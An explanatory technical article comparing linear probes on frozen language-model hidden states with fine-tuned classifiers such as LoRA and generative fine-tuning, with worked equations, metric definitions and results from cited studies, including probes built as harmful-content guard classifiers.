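# Linear probes on frozen language-model hidden states compared with fine-tuned classifiers

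## Frozen hidden states, linear probes and fine-tuned heads

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam and not spam, harmful and harmless requests, or five kinds of patent. A common way to build one is to take a language model, a neural network that has already learned to predict words from a very large body of text, and adapt it with labelled examples. One method leaves the pretrained model (the backbone) unchanged and fits a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to the vectors that the backbone computes as it processes the text. The other method, fine-tuning, continues training the backbone itself on the labelled examples.

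Fitting a linear probe takes very little compute. Fine-tuning a model with billions of weights takes much more, and it produces a second set of weights to store and serve. The first question is therefore which method classifies better, and by how much. The second, more theoretical question is what the difference shows about the backbone. If a linear classifier on the untouched model matches fine-tuning, the pretrained vectors already held the distinction in a form that is easy to use. If it falls short, the distinction may be missing or present in a form that a linear classifier cannot pick up. The third question is practical and concerns when a probe can replace fine-tuning.

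### From tokens to hidden states

Most current language models are decoders, which process text from left to right and predict what comes next. They work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from other positions into each token's vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms every vector separately. In another of Keller and Eisenmann's examples, the initial vector for "bat" may carry features of both the animal and the sport, and attention may remove the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

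The paper behind the first GPT model, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, puts the whole computation in three lines:

h₀ = U Wₑ + Wₚ

hₗ = transformer_block(hₗ₋₁), for each layer l from 1 to n

P(next token) = softmax(hₙ Wₑᵀ)

Here U stands for the tokens, Wₑ for the table of token vectors and Wₚ for the vectors that mark position. The softmax function turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Each hₗ holds one vector per token, called a hidden state or activation. The first GPT had 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes an open model with about seven billion weights, 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Anyone can get these hidden states with the software library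 documented on Hugging Face's *Mistral* page, which returns one set for the initial embeddings and one for each layer, 33 in all.

A classifier needs one vector per text, but a 500-token text has 500 vectors at every layer. In a decoder, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's state can draw on the whole text. This state is therefore the usual summary. Radford and colleagues used it, and the standard classification head in the Hugging Face library still does. BERT, an older kind of model called an encoder, lets attention run in both directions and has a special token for classification, which decoders lack. In the first release of Mistral 7B, attention in each layer reached back at most 4,096 tokens, but each additional layer extended the reach by another window, up to a theoretical limit of about 131,000 tokens.

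The last hidden state can draw on the whole text but may still summarize it poorly, because pretraining shaped it to predict the next token. The topic or tone of a text matters for that prediction only as far as it affects what comes next. One remedy is to wrap the text in a prompt containing the classification question, so that the natural next token is the answer. A probe on the resulting state is called a prompted probe.

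### One equation, two ways to train it

Write h(x) for the last-token state of a text x, a vector of d numbers, and suppose there are C classes. Both methods then use the same classifier:

p(y | x) = softmax(W h(x) + b)

W is a table of C rows and d columns, and b is a list of C offsets. The score of a class is the dot product of its row with the hidden state, plus its offset. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) over the labelled examples.

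Training a linear probe minimises that loss over W and b only. Because h stays fixed, each training text becomes a list of d numbers with a label, and the task is ordinary logistic regression. In joint fine-tuning, W and b are called the classification head, and training adjusts them together with weights inside h. Geometrically, training a probe fits flat boundaries between points whose positions were fixed by pretraining, while joint fine-tuning can also move the points.

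Fitting a probe is a convex problem (Alain and Bengio, 2016, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*), so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Joint fine-tuning offers no such guarantee, and two runs that differ only in their random seed can reach different solutions. Because h is fixed, the backbone also has to process each training text only once. Alain and Bengio, who worked with images, could run about 100 examples a second through their network, but could read 6,000 a second from disk once they had saved the hidden states.

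The two methods are also nested, because joint fine-tuning can leave h unchanged. The best fine-tuned classifier must therefore fit the *training* examples at least as well as the best probe on the same state. This guarantee doesn't extend to new texts, which require experiments to compare the methods, because the additional trainable parameters may have fit chance patterns in the training set.

### LoRA, partial and generative fine-tuning

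Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so most of the fine-tuned classifiers in recent comparisons use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021, *LoRA*). It keeps each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W₀ + BA. If W₀ has m inputs and n outputs, A is r × m and B is n × r, where the rank r is a small number such as 8. Training then updates r × (m + n) numbers instead of m × n. B starts at zero, so the model initially computes exactly what it did before. On the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, with r = 4 and only two attention matrices adapted per layer, LoRA cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes with no obvious loss of quality. On RoBERTa-base, a small encoder, it averaged 87.2 on a standard set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 86.4 for full fine-tuning in earlier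 work.

LoRA changes the model's hidden states, so for comparing methods, it belongs with joint fine-tuning. Papers sometimes describe a model with LoRA as having a frozen base because W₀ never changes.

Partial fine-tuning trains only the last layer or layers and freezes the rest. Hu and colleagues include a baseline that trains only the last two layers of GPT-2.

Generative fine-tuning adds no new head. The developer turns each example into a prompt followed by the name of the correct label and trains the model to write that name. The loss is the sum of −log p over the label's tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the preceding label tokens. The model outputs text, which software must match to one of the allowed labels, and computing a probability for each class takes extra work.

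### How much each method trains

With two classes, the softmax depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a binary probe needs only one row of weights and one offset. On Mistral 7B, that makes 4,096 + 1 = 4,097 parameters. For the fine-tuned versions, *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2026), a study of patent classification, reports 21.0 million parameters for a head plus rank-8 LoRA and 167.8 million for generative fine-tuning.

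| Method on Mistral 7B | What training changes | Parameters trained |
|---|---|---|
| Binary linear probe | W and b | 4,097 |
| Head with rank-8 LoRA | W, b and thin matrices in every layer | 21.0 million |
| Generative, rank-64 LoRA | thin matrices in every layer | 167.8 million |
| Partial, last layer only | W, b and all weights of layer 32 | about 218 million |
| Full fine-tuning | everything | about 7.2 billion |

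The LoRA counts follow from the dimensions that Jiang and colleagues give. Each layer has four attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices, whose input and output dimensions add up to 81,920. Multiplying by 32 layers and by rank 8 gives 20.97 million parameters, and the small head makes up the rest. Rank 64 gives 167.8 million. The eightfold difference between the two fine-tuned runs therefore comes from the choice of rank, and a generative run at rank 8 would train about as many parameters as the run with a head. The last-layer figure follows from the same dimensions. Training that single layer in full updates about ten times as many weights as rank-8 LoRA does across all 32 layers.

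These counts are a poor guide to how much computation it takes to use a classifier. Classifying a new text with a probe still requires running the backbone, at least up to the layer that the probe uses. The probe adds almost no computation only when the backbone is already processing the text for another purpose, as with the misuse monitors built for Google's own deployed model in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

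### Measures of performance

Accuracy, the share of texts that a classifier labels correctly, is misleading when one class is rare. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 99 harmless requests has an accuracy of 98.9%, slightly below the 99% of a classifier that never flags anything.

Other measures separate the two kinds of error. The false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier misses, here 10 in 100. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that it flags, here 99 in 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct (90 of 189, or 48%), and recall is the share of positives caught (90%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.62. With several classes, macro-F1 averages the F1 of each class, while micro-F1 pools the counts across classes before computing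 F1. When every text has exactly one label and the calculation includes every class, micro-F1 equals accuracy.

All of these depend on a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a text. Raising it reduces false positives but increases false negatives. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a single threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. But it averages over thresholds that nobody would use, so a classifier with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection rate at the very low false positive rates that a busy service requires.

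A classifier is well calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the texts given a probability of 0.8 are positive. Expected calibration error, a common summary, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and the share correct in each bin, weighted by bin size. A classifier can rank texts perfectly and still be badly calibrated. For example, squaring every probability leaves AUROC unchanged because the order stays the same, but it turns a calibrated 0.8 into 0.64.

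### Where the comparison came from

Alain and Bengio proposed probes as a diagnostic tool rather than a replacement for fine-tuning. They compared them to thermometers placed throughout a network, which measure it without affecting it. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the error of a linear probe fell almost continuously, from 99% at the input to 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. They also built an extremely deep network with a shortcut around its first half, and probes showed that this half remained unused after training.

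Probe error falls steadily because successive layers put information about the image into a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. They can't add information about the image, since each layer computes its output from the layer before. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a raw dump of an image file. The dump contains more information, but only the photograph would alert a person to the danger. A probe therefore tests whether a property is linearly decodable, meaning that a linear classifier can predict it from hidden states on examples outside its training set. Even a good result needs careful interpretation, because on handwritten digits, the layers of a network with random, *untrained* weights were enough to reduce probe error from 8% to 2%.

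*To Tune or Not to Tune?* (Peters, Ruder and Smith, 2019) compared frozen features with fine-tuning on seven tasks, using two early encoders, ELMo and BERT. With BERT, both methods scored 84.6% on MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence implies another. Fine-tuning BERT led by only half a point on the sentiment of film reviews, but by 6.7 points on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. With ELMo, frozen features won most of the comparisons, including MultiNLI by 3.2 points. Peters and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning does best when the new task resembles the pretraining task, and BERT's pretraining had included judging whether one sentence comes after another in a text. They acknowledge that the two models' different architectures may also explain the pattern.

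Those results are weaker evidence about linear probes than they seem, because the frozen features went into sizeable task-specific networks. Peters and colleagues also fit plain logistic regressions to BERT's averaged hidden states before and after fine-tuning, and the regressions performed better after fine-tuning at every layer. Their most informative comparison was a side experiment that used ELMo to find names of people and places in news text. With only a thin output layer on top, the frozen model scored an F1 of 91.9 and the best fine-tuned one 95.5. With a recurrent network between the frozen features and the output layer, the frozen model also reached 95.5.

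In that case, the whole advantage of fine-tuning was a readout gap, because a better classifier on the same frozen model recovered it. The representation gap is the advantage that remains over the best classifiers anyone has tried on frozen hidden states, and closing it may require changing those states. The label "representation gap" is always provisional, since someone may find a better classifier.

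## Building the probe: prompt, token, layer and penalty

A badly built probe exaggerates the advantage of fine-tuning, because part of the difference then comes from the way the probe was built. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Wrap each text in a prompt that states the classification question.
2. Run the frozen model over the prompt once, without generating any text.
3. Store the hidden state of one token, or a summary of several, at one or more layers.
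4. Standardise each dimension of the stored states.
5. Fit a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.
6. Choose the layer and the strength of the penalty on examples that play no part in the final test.

Saving one vector per layer for each text takes little storage. With Mistral 7B, at two bytes per number, 10,000 texts take about 82 megabytes for one layer and 2.7 gigabytes for all 33 sets of hidden states. If each text had 500 tokens, saving a vector for every token would take 500 times as much.

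### From hidden state to probability

Standardising replaces each number hⱼ in a state with zⱼ = (hⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ, where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of that dimension over the training texts. This keeps a few high-variance dimensions from dominating the probe (*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, 2026).

With two classes, labelled 1 and 0, fitting the probe means minimising

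J(w, b) = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

where pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·zᵢ + b))).

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this loss on last-token states. The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the probe gives each correct label a high probability. The second term penalizes large weights. It is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a constant λ that sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty excludes the offset b, so the probe can adjust b to how common each class is without increasing the penalty.

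The penalty is necessary because a state usually has more dimensions than there are training texts. A flat boundary can then almost always separate the training texts perfectly, whatever their labels, so perfect training accuracy is uninformative. With such a boundary, scaling up all the weights always lowers the cross-entropy, so without a penalty the weights would grow without limit.

For example, a three-dimensional state h = (2, −1, 14), with training means of (1, 0, 10) and standard deviations of (0.5, 1, 8), standardises to z = (2, −1, 0.5). The third number is the largest in h, but it's only half a standard deviation above its mean. With w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.4) and b = −0.8, the score is 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.8 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. The text adds 0.20 to the cross-entropy if its true label is 1, and 1.70 if it is 0.

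Suppose the label is 1. Doubling w and b raises the probability to 0.95 and cuts the cross-entropy to 0.05, but it also raises the sum of squared weights from 1.05 to 4.20. With λ = 0.1, the total loss for this text rises from 0.31 to 0.47, so the smaller weights are better. With λ = 0.01, it falls from 0.21 to 0.09, so the larger weights are better. The software library scikit-learn sets the penalty through C = 1/(2λN), so a small C means a strong penalty.

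### Wrapping the text in a question

Ending the prompt with a question helps because predicting the answer requires information about the class at the position the probe uses.

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-Augmented Linear Probing*, tested this on GPT-J, an open decoder. Their template turns "very interesting." into "Review: very interesting. Sentiment:". A second version also puts one labelled example of each class in front, choosing the training text closest to the centre of its class. They compared both with in-context learning, where the prompt contains all the labelled examples and the model simply writes the answer. These are the mean accuracies over 11 tasks, in percent:

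| Method on GPT-J | 4 examples per class | 8 examples per class | All training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, text alone | 53.6 | 59.3 | 79.8 |
| Logistic regression, template | 58.0 | 63.5 | 83.4 |
| Logistic regression, template and examples | 63.5 | 66.5 | 83.3 |
| In-context learning | 63.2 | 63.9 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | – | – | 87.9 |

With all the training data, the template reduced the difference between the plain probe and fine-tuning from 8.1 points to 4.5. No weight in GPT-J changed, so the 3.6 points gained were part of the readout gap. Much of the remaining difference came from tasks that compare two sentences. On MultiNLI, the prompted probe scored 76.3% and fine-tuning 87.5%, while on classifying questions by type the two methods scored within a point of each other.

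Adding labelled examples to the prompt is riskier. They helped when data were scarce, but with all the training data they only made the prompt longer. They can also do harm. In classifying film reviews by sentiment, accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 84.9% depending on which two examples came first, and the worst pair included a negative phrase labelled as positive.

Stating the task in the prompt matters more than the exact wording. Buckmann and Hill (2024), in *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers*, tried eight wordings on two tasks. With small training sets, prompts with few or no instructions lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2, while prompts with complete instructions differed by only about 0.05. Newer models are also sensitive to the prompt, though less so. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*,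 put seven prompts around sentences from company reports and asked whether each sentence concerned corporate governance. The accuracy of last-token probes varied by 3 to 5 points across the prompts, and the bare sentence did worst on all three models. Probes on the mean over tokens varied by only 0.6 to 2.4 points. One likely reason is that in a decoder, the tokens of the text can't attend to a question that comes after them, so changing the question doesn't change their states.

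### One token, the mean or learned attention

The main argument for using the last token in a prompted probe is that the answer would come next. The drawback is that one vector has to hold everything relevant. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025), a study of vectors that represent whole texts, found that last-token vectors became much worse as inputs grew longer, while averages over tokens were more stable.

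A mean probe averages over all n tokens. Because the classifier is linear, averaging the states and then scoring them gives the same result as scoring every token and averaging the scores, which is how Kramár and colleagues define it:

s = b + (1/n) Σⱼ w·hⱼ

This uses evidence from anywhere in the text. But if only one phrase matters, the average divides its contribution by n.

Experiments have not found one way of choosing or combining tokens that always works best. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found that averaging over tokens made the signal available in earlier layers, while the last token did better in deeper ones, with an AUROC of about 0.8. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), averaging raised AUROC for sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015 on three models, too little to be statistically significant. Taking the highest-scoring token was worse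 in every case, but that test scored all tokens with a direction fitted at the last one. Hazenoot and colleagues got their best results on two of three topics by fitting probes to the maximum of each dimension over tokens. On the third topic, the last token worked best.

An attention probe learns which tokens to use. In the version by EleutherAI, an open research group, the score with a single attention head is

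αⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ + cj) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ + ck)

s = Σⱼ αⱼ (v·hⱼ)

The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, v determines what that token contributes to the class score, and c makes the weight rise or fall with position j. With several heads, each has its own q, c and v, and the probe adds up their scores. For example, if three tokens have attention scores of 0, 0 and 2, and contributions v·hⱼ of −1, 0 and 3, their weights are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, and the weighted sum is 2.25, compared with 0.67 for a plain average.

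The mean and last-token probes are special cases of the attention probe. With q and c at zero, every token has equal weight, and with a very large c, nearly all the weight falls on the last token. In EleutherAI's tests, eight-head attention probes mostly beat mean probes on one collection of datasets, but they weren't clearly better than last-token probes on another, where the last token already did better than the mean. Fitting an attention probe is not a convex problem, unlike fitting the simpler probes. Since the weights αⱼ depend on the states, an attention probe isn't a linear classifier, so its success doesn't show that a property is linearly decodable from any one state or from the average.

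### One layer or several

Using the last layer is simplest because it needs no search, but pretraining tuned that layer to predict the next token, and earlier layers often work better for other tasks. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared every layer of three models on a standard set of text-embedding tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

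Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran more than 144,000 probing evaluations on vision and language models, and also looked at the intermediate results inside each layer. For language models, they recommend probing the rescaled vector that enters the feed-forward step at 60% of the model's depth, which would be in the 19th of 32 layers on Mistral 7B. This fixed choice recovered on average 86% of the gain from probing the best position for each model and task. They chose it after seeing which positions did best, so it may do somewhat less well elsewhere. It's still a sensible default when there are too few labelled texts to search for the best position, and a service that only outputs the label can skip the later layers.

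Combining layers avoids having to choose one. The simplest way is to join all their states into one long vector, but on Mistral 7B that vector has about 135,000 numbers. Hazenoot and colleagues instead fit one linear classifier per layer, then a small logistic regression on the layers' scores. To train this second stage, they score each training text with classifiers fitted without it. Otherwise, the layers that overfit most would look the most reliable.

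### Using every token and every layer

In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) built probes that combine all tokens and layers. They meant the probes to replace guard models, the separate language models that many services use to screen requests for harmful content. The probe first condenses each layer's tokens into one vector, then combines the layer vectors into a single vector for a linear classifier.

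The experiments tested three ways to condense the vectors from different tokens or layers into one. The first takes the mean or maximum of each dimension. The second gives each token or layer x a score tanh(w·x), turns the scores into weights with a softmax and takes the weighted average. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, no token or layer can get more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another, so the result stays fairly close to a plain average. The third is full multi-head attention, which lets tokens exchange information again before the probe averages them.

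The backbone was Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. Meyoyan and Del Corro trained and tested on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, and separately on WildGuardMix, a larger set covering many kinds of harm. The times and memory in the table include the backbone, which alone takes 26.4 milliseconds per prompt and 6.5 gigabytes.

| Classifier | F1 on ToxicChat | F1 on WildGuardMix | Parameters added | Time per prompt | Peak memory |
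|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, pooling | 73.5 | 82.8 | 3,000 | 29.7 ms | 6.5 GB |
| Probe, weighted average | 80.5 | 86.0 | 100,000 | 30.9 ms | 6.7 GB |
| Probe, multi-head attention | 84.5 | 88.6 | 35 million | 40.3 ms | 7.0 GB |
| ToxicChat-T5, separate model | 82.2 | – | 780 million | 88.3 ms | 8.0 GB |
| WildGuard, separate model | – | 88.9 | 7 billion | 100.3 ms | 21.1 GB |

The largest probe matched or nearly matched the separate models in less than half the time. The three probes ranked in the same order on two larger backbones, and also when probes trained on WildGuardMix were tested on ToxicChat, although all three scored much lower there. The largest scored 72.9 on ToxicChat, compared with 70.8 for WildGuard.

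These results support reusing a model that is already running, but they are weaker evidence about how probes compare with fine-tuning. The largest probe has 35 million trainable parameters, more than the 21 million of the rank-8 LoRA classifier on the much bigger Mistral 7B, and is a probe only in the sense that the backbone stays frozen. Meyoyan and Del Corro didn't fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B itself on the same two safety datasets, so the experiment can't show whether a performance gap comes from the readout or the representation. They also tried about 100 configurations per dataset on validation data, which is easy with small probes but takes a lot of compute with fine-tuned models.

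### Choosing on held-out data

If the combination of layer, penalty and prompt is chosen for its test score, that score overestimates the probe's accuracy on new data. Even if 33 layers were equally good, their measured accuracies would differ by chance, and the highest would be partly due to luck.

Nested cross-validation avoids this. The experimenter sets aside part of the data and uses cross-validation on the rest to compare every combination of layer and penalty. They then refit the probe with the best combination on all of the remaining data and score it once on the part set aside. Repeating this with different splits and averaging the scores estimates the performance of the whole procedure, including the search.

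*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether a small model would solve a programming task, repeating the procedure over 50 splits of the data. AUROC ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878 across the top eight layers, so choosing among them made little difference. The selected layer changed from split to split, and the most common choice was selected only 16 times. The whole procedure reached an AUROC of 0.881. The search selected the strongest available penalty most often, which usually means that it should have included stronger ones.

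For language models, the shortcut has inflated results little, if at all. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the best of 12 layers with a layer chosen on held-out data and found differences of 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found no consistent inflation from tuning its probes' settings. But in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probed models of brain recordings, the average inflation was 0.034 and the largest 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the model's output only because the layer had been chosen using test data. Even an inflation of 0.01 or 0.02 matters when a probe and a fine-tuned model differ by that little.

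Buckmann and Hill set the penalty to the weakest of the 100 values that their software tries by default, instead of searching for the best one. This value gave the most accurate probes with both 10 and 100 training examples, though accuracy barely depended on the penalty. The value is still above zero, so the result doesn't show that a probe can do without a penalty.

### Tens of examples against a prompted GPT-4

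Buckmann and Hill's main experiment is a good test of the whole recipe with very little data. The Bank of England, where both work, published a revised version of their paper in 2025 as *Improving text classification*. The experiment covered 17 sentence-classification tasks with two to four classes, including film reviews, spam comments, irony in tweets and the tone of central-bank statements. The backbone was Llama-2-7B, quantised to about four bits per weight so it could run on an ordinary computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. They wrapped each sentence in a prompt and fitted a penalised logistic regression to the last-layer state at the end of the prompt. For each training size, they repeated this 50 times with different samples.

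Mean accuracy was 0.69 with 10 training examples, counted across all classes. It rose to 0.75 with 30, 0.80 with 100, 0.82 with 250 and 0.83 with 400. GPT-4, prompted with the question and no examples, averaged 0.77. Llama-2-7B's own answers to the same prompts averaged 0.62.

The probe eventually overtook GPT-4 on 13 of the 17 tasks, but this took more examples than the averages suggest. With 100 examples, the probe had the higher average, but GPT-4 was still ahead on 11 tasks. The probe's lead came entirely from two tasks, detecting clickbait (0.97 against 0.72) and judging whether a tweet favours atheism (0.77 against 0.47). Without those two, GPT-4 would have led very slightly, at about 0.79. With 400 examples, the probe had the higher average even without them, at 0.81 against 0.79.

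Removing the prompt made the probe need more data on most tasks. To beat GPT-4 on tweets about abortion, the probe needed 20 examples per class with the prompt and 83 without it. On the sentiment of financial news, it needed 67 per class with the prompt and never matched GPT-4 without it. Spam was an exception, where the probe needed 125 per class with the prompt and 100 without it.

Buckmann and Hill also argue that anyone who relies on a prompted model needs labelled texts to check that it works, and could use those texts to train a probe instead. Even with 100 labelled texts, an observed accuracy of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval 0.18 wide. They used the same small labelled set to train the probe and to compare it with GPT-4. GPT-4 was clearly ahead at any set size on only three tasks, while the probe was clearly ahead on seven by the time the set reached 400 texts.

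Ten or 30 examples are enough to fit weights in 4,096 dimensions, even though some dimensions can match the labels by chance. With seven texts per class, about two dimensions would separate the classes perfectly even if all 4,096 were unrelated to the label. Buckmann and Hill attribute the probe's success to strong correlations among the dimensions, which mean that it doesn't have to pick out the few useful ones. The ten directions along which the states varied most accounted for a median of 63% of the variance with the prompt and 39% without it, so the prompt seems to help partly by making the states differ in fewer ways. Rescaling the directions to equal variance reduced accuracy because it let the probe give weight to minor directions that matched the labels by chance.

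This study compared probes with a prompted GPT-4 rather than a fine-tuned classifier, so its results don't measure the gap between probes and fine-tuning. The GPT-4 version dates from late 2023, and a current model would probably score higher on many of these tasks. A probe could use a newer backbone too, although the choice of backbone mattered little in this study. Llama-2-13B and a newer three-billion-parameter model both averaged 0.79 with 100 examples.

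### Why a probe can beat the model's own answer

With 100 examples, the probe was 18 points more accurate than the answers of the model whose states it used. Buckmann and Hill explain this by splitting the probe's score into three parts.

Let h be the last-layer state from which the model computes its next token, and let u₊ and u₋ be the output vectors for "Yes" and "No". The model's scores for the two answers are l₊ = u₊·h and l₋ = u₋·h, and it prefers "Yes" when l₊ is larger. Now fit a logistic regression to those two scores alone, which gives a₀ + a₊l₊ + a₋l₋. The full probe's log-odds, w·h + b, are then

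w·h + b = (l₊ − l₋) + [a₀ + (a₊ − 1)l₊ + (a₋ + 1)l₋] + [(w − a₊u₊ − a₋u₋)·h + b − a₀]

Both versions of the paper misprint the last bracket, and this form makes the two sides equal. (They also leave out the minus sign in front of the log-likelihood in the loss.)

The first part is the model's own answer. The second corrects the boundary between "Yes" and "No", for instance when the model outputs "No" too often. The third adds information from directions in the hidden state that have little or no effect on the choice between those two words.

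Suppose l₊ = 1.0 and l₋ = 1.4. The model's log-odds are −0.4, so it outputs "No". If it outputs "No" slightly too often on the training data, the second part may add 0.2, which still leaves "No". If a third direction, unrelated to either word, then adds 1.2, the total rises to 1.0 and the probe's probability for "Yes" is 0.73.

Buckmann and Hill also tested the logistic regression on the answer scores alone. It beat the model's own answers on several tasks but did worse than the full probe, so a corrected boundary explains only part of the improvement. Hazenoot and colleagues' probes on newer models also beat the models' own yes-or-no answers, in all 12 combinations of model and topic, by an average of 6.1 points of accuracy and 0.046 of AUROC. Moving a threshold can't change AUROC, so at least the AUROC gain must come from ranking the texts differently.

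Unlike the prompted model, the probe had labelled examples, so this doesn't show that the model already had the right answer and failed to output it. Some of what the probe learns is how the annotators separated the classes, which may not have been in any prompt. The decomposition also applies only to the last layer, because the answer is not a linear function of the hidden state at earlier layers.

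### Common faults

Several mistakes produce a probe that runs without errors and gives wrong results.

- *Padding read as the last token.* Software processes texts in batches and fills the shorter ones up with padding tokens. If the padding comes at the end, the final position belongs to the text only for the longest one in the batch. Accuracy drops, and the same text gets a different score depending on which others share its batch. Running one text alone and then in a batch reveals the problem. Averages suffer too unless they leave padding out, as Odonnat and colleagues and Meyoyan and Del Corro do.
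- *Too weak a penalty.* Training accuracy is perfect, accuracy on held-out texts is much lower, and many of the wrong predictions have probabilities close to 0 or 1. The weights also change a lot between training samples. A stronger penalty should improve the held-out results.
- *A layer chosen on test data.* The typical sign is a single layer that stands out from its neighbours and loses its lead on new texts. Choosing the prompt this way has the same effect. Hazenoot and colleagues acknowledge that they picked prompts partly on the sentences they then reported results for.
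- *A different prompt in use than in training.* The probe's weights fit states produced by one template, so even a small change in formatting can shift the scores.
- *A shortcut such as text length.* In Di Cicco's study, the length of the prompt alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657. Subtracting the linear effect of length from every dimension lowered the probe's result from 0.881 to 0.842, so most of its signal came from something else.

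## Training the fine-tuned classifiers and comparing them fairly

In joint fine-tuning, training on each labelled text updates the backbone as well as the head's weights W and offsets b. How well this works depends partly on the head's initial weights.

### How the loss reaches the backbone

Take one text whose correct label is y. Its loss is L = −log p_y, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the class scores is

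g = p − e_y

Here p lists the predicted probabilities, and e_y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so g is the prediction error. The chain rule turns it into a gradient for the head and another for the hidden state:

∂L/∂W = g hᵀ

∂L/∂h = Wᵀ g

Fitting a probe requires only ∂L/∂W and ∂L/∂b. Joint fine-tuning also backpropagates ∂L/∂h through the layers to compute a gradient for every trainable weight in them. With LoRA, those weights are the thin matrices A and B. Because B starts at zero and the gradient for A has B as a factor, the first step changes B but not A.

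The gradient for the hidden state contains W, so the head determines the direction in which training pushes the states. With two classes, a step pushes the state of a class-1 text along (1 − p₁)(w₁ − w₀), where w₁ and w₀ are the rows of W. This direction is random if the rows are random.

For example, suppose the pretrained states already separate the classes, with a class-1 text at (2, 0) and a class-0 text at (−2, 0), and the random rows give w₁ − w₀ = (−0.1, 0.3). The head then gives the class-1 text a probability of only 0.45 of belonging to class 1. The push on its state is 0.55 × (−0.1, 0.3), or about (−0.06, 0.17), which points towards the wrong class in the first dimension. One step on both texts, with a learning rate of 0.1, changes w₁ − w₀ to (0.12, 0.3). This reverses the push in the first dimension, so the first update to the backbone works against the later ones.

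Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, write the general case as a product. After one step with learning rate η on N texts, the state of text j changes by approximately

Δhⱼ ≈ (η/N) Σₙ Kⱼₙ Wᵀ (e_yₙ − pₙ)

Kⱼₙ measures how much an update computed on text n affects text j, and it changes slowly during training. When Ren and colleagues started with a random head, Wᵀ changed a lot in the first steps, which can move the hidden states in inconsistent directions.

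One remedy is to fit the head first, as a probe, and then train everything. If the head already fits the training examples, however, almost no prediction error remains and the backbone barely changes. In one of Ren and colleagues' experiments, which adapted an image network to a new set of photographs, the best results came from stopping the initial head training before it converged. *Parameter-Efficient Tuning Makes a Good Classification Head* (2022) instead fits the initial head together with LoRA or a similar method. It argues that a head fitted to frozen states alone may be too weak if the new task is very different from pretraining. The early updates can also damage pretrained features, which matters most when the test data differ from the training data.

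### Label words as a ready-made head

Generative fine-tuning relies on the output vectors that the model already has. Every token v in the vocabulary has its own vector u_v, and the model gives that token the probability

p(v | prompt) = exp(u_v·h) / Σ exp(u_v′·h)

where the sum runs over all tokens v′ in the vocabulary. If every label is a single token, software can keep only the K label tokens and rescale their probabilities:

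p(y | x) = exp(u_y·h) / Σₖ exp(uₖ·h)

A classification head can use the output vectors of the label words as its rows and set its offsets to zero. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) fine-tune the encoder RoBERTa-large with this kind of head in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*. It adds no parameters, while an ordinary two-class head on that model adds 2,048 random ones.

Training over the whole vocabulary adds one more term to the loss. Let m be the total probability of the K label tokens. Then

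−log p(v_y | prompt) = −log p(y | x) − log m

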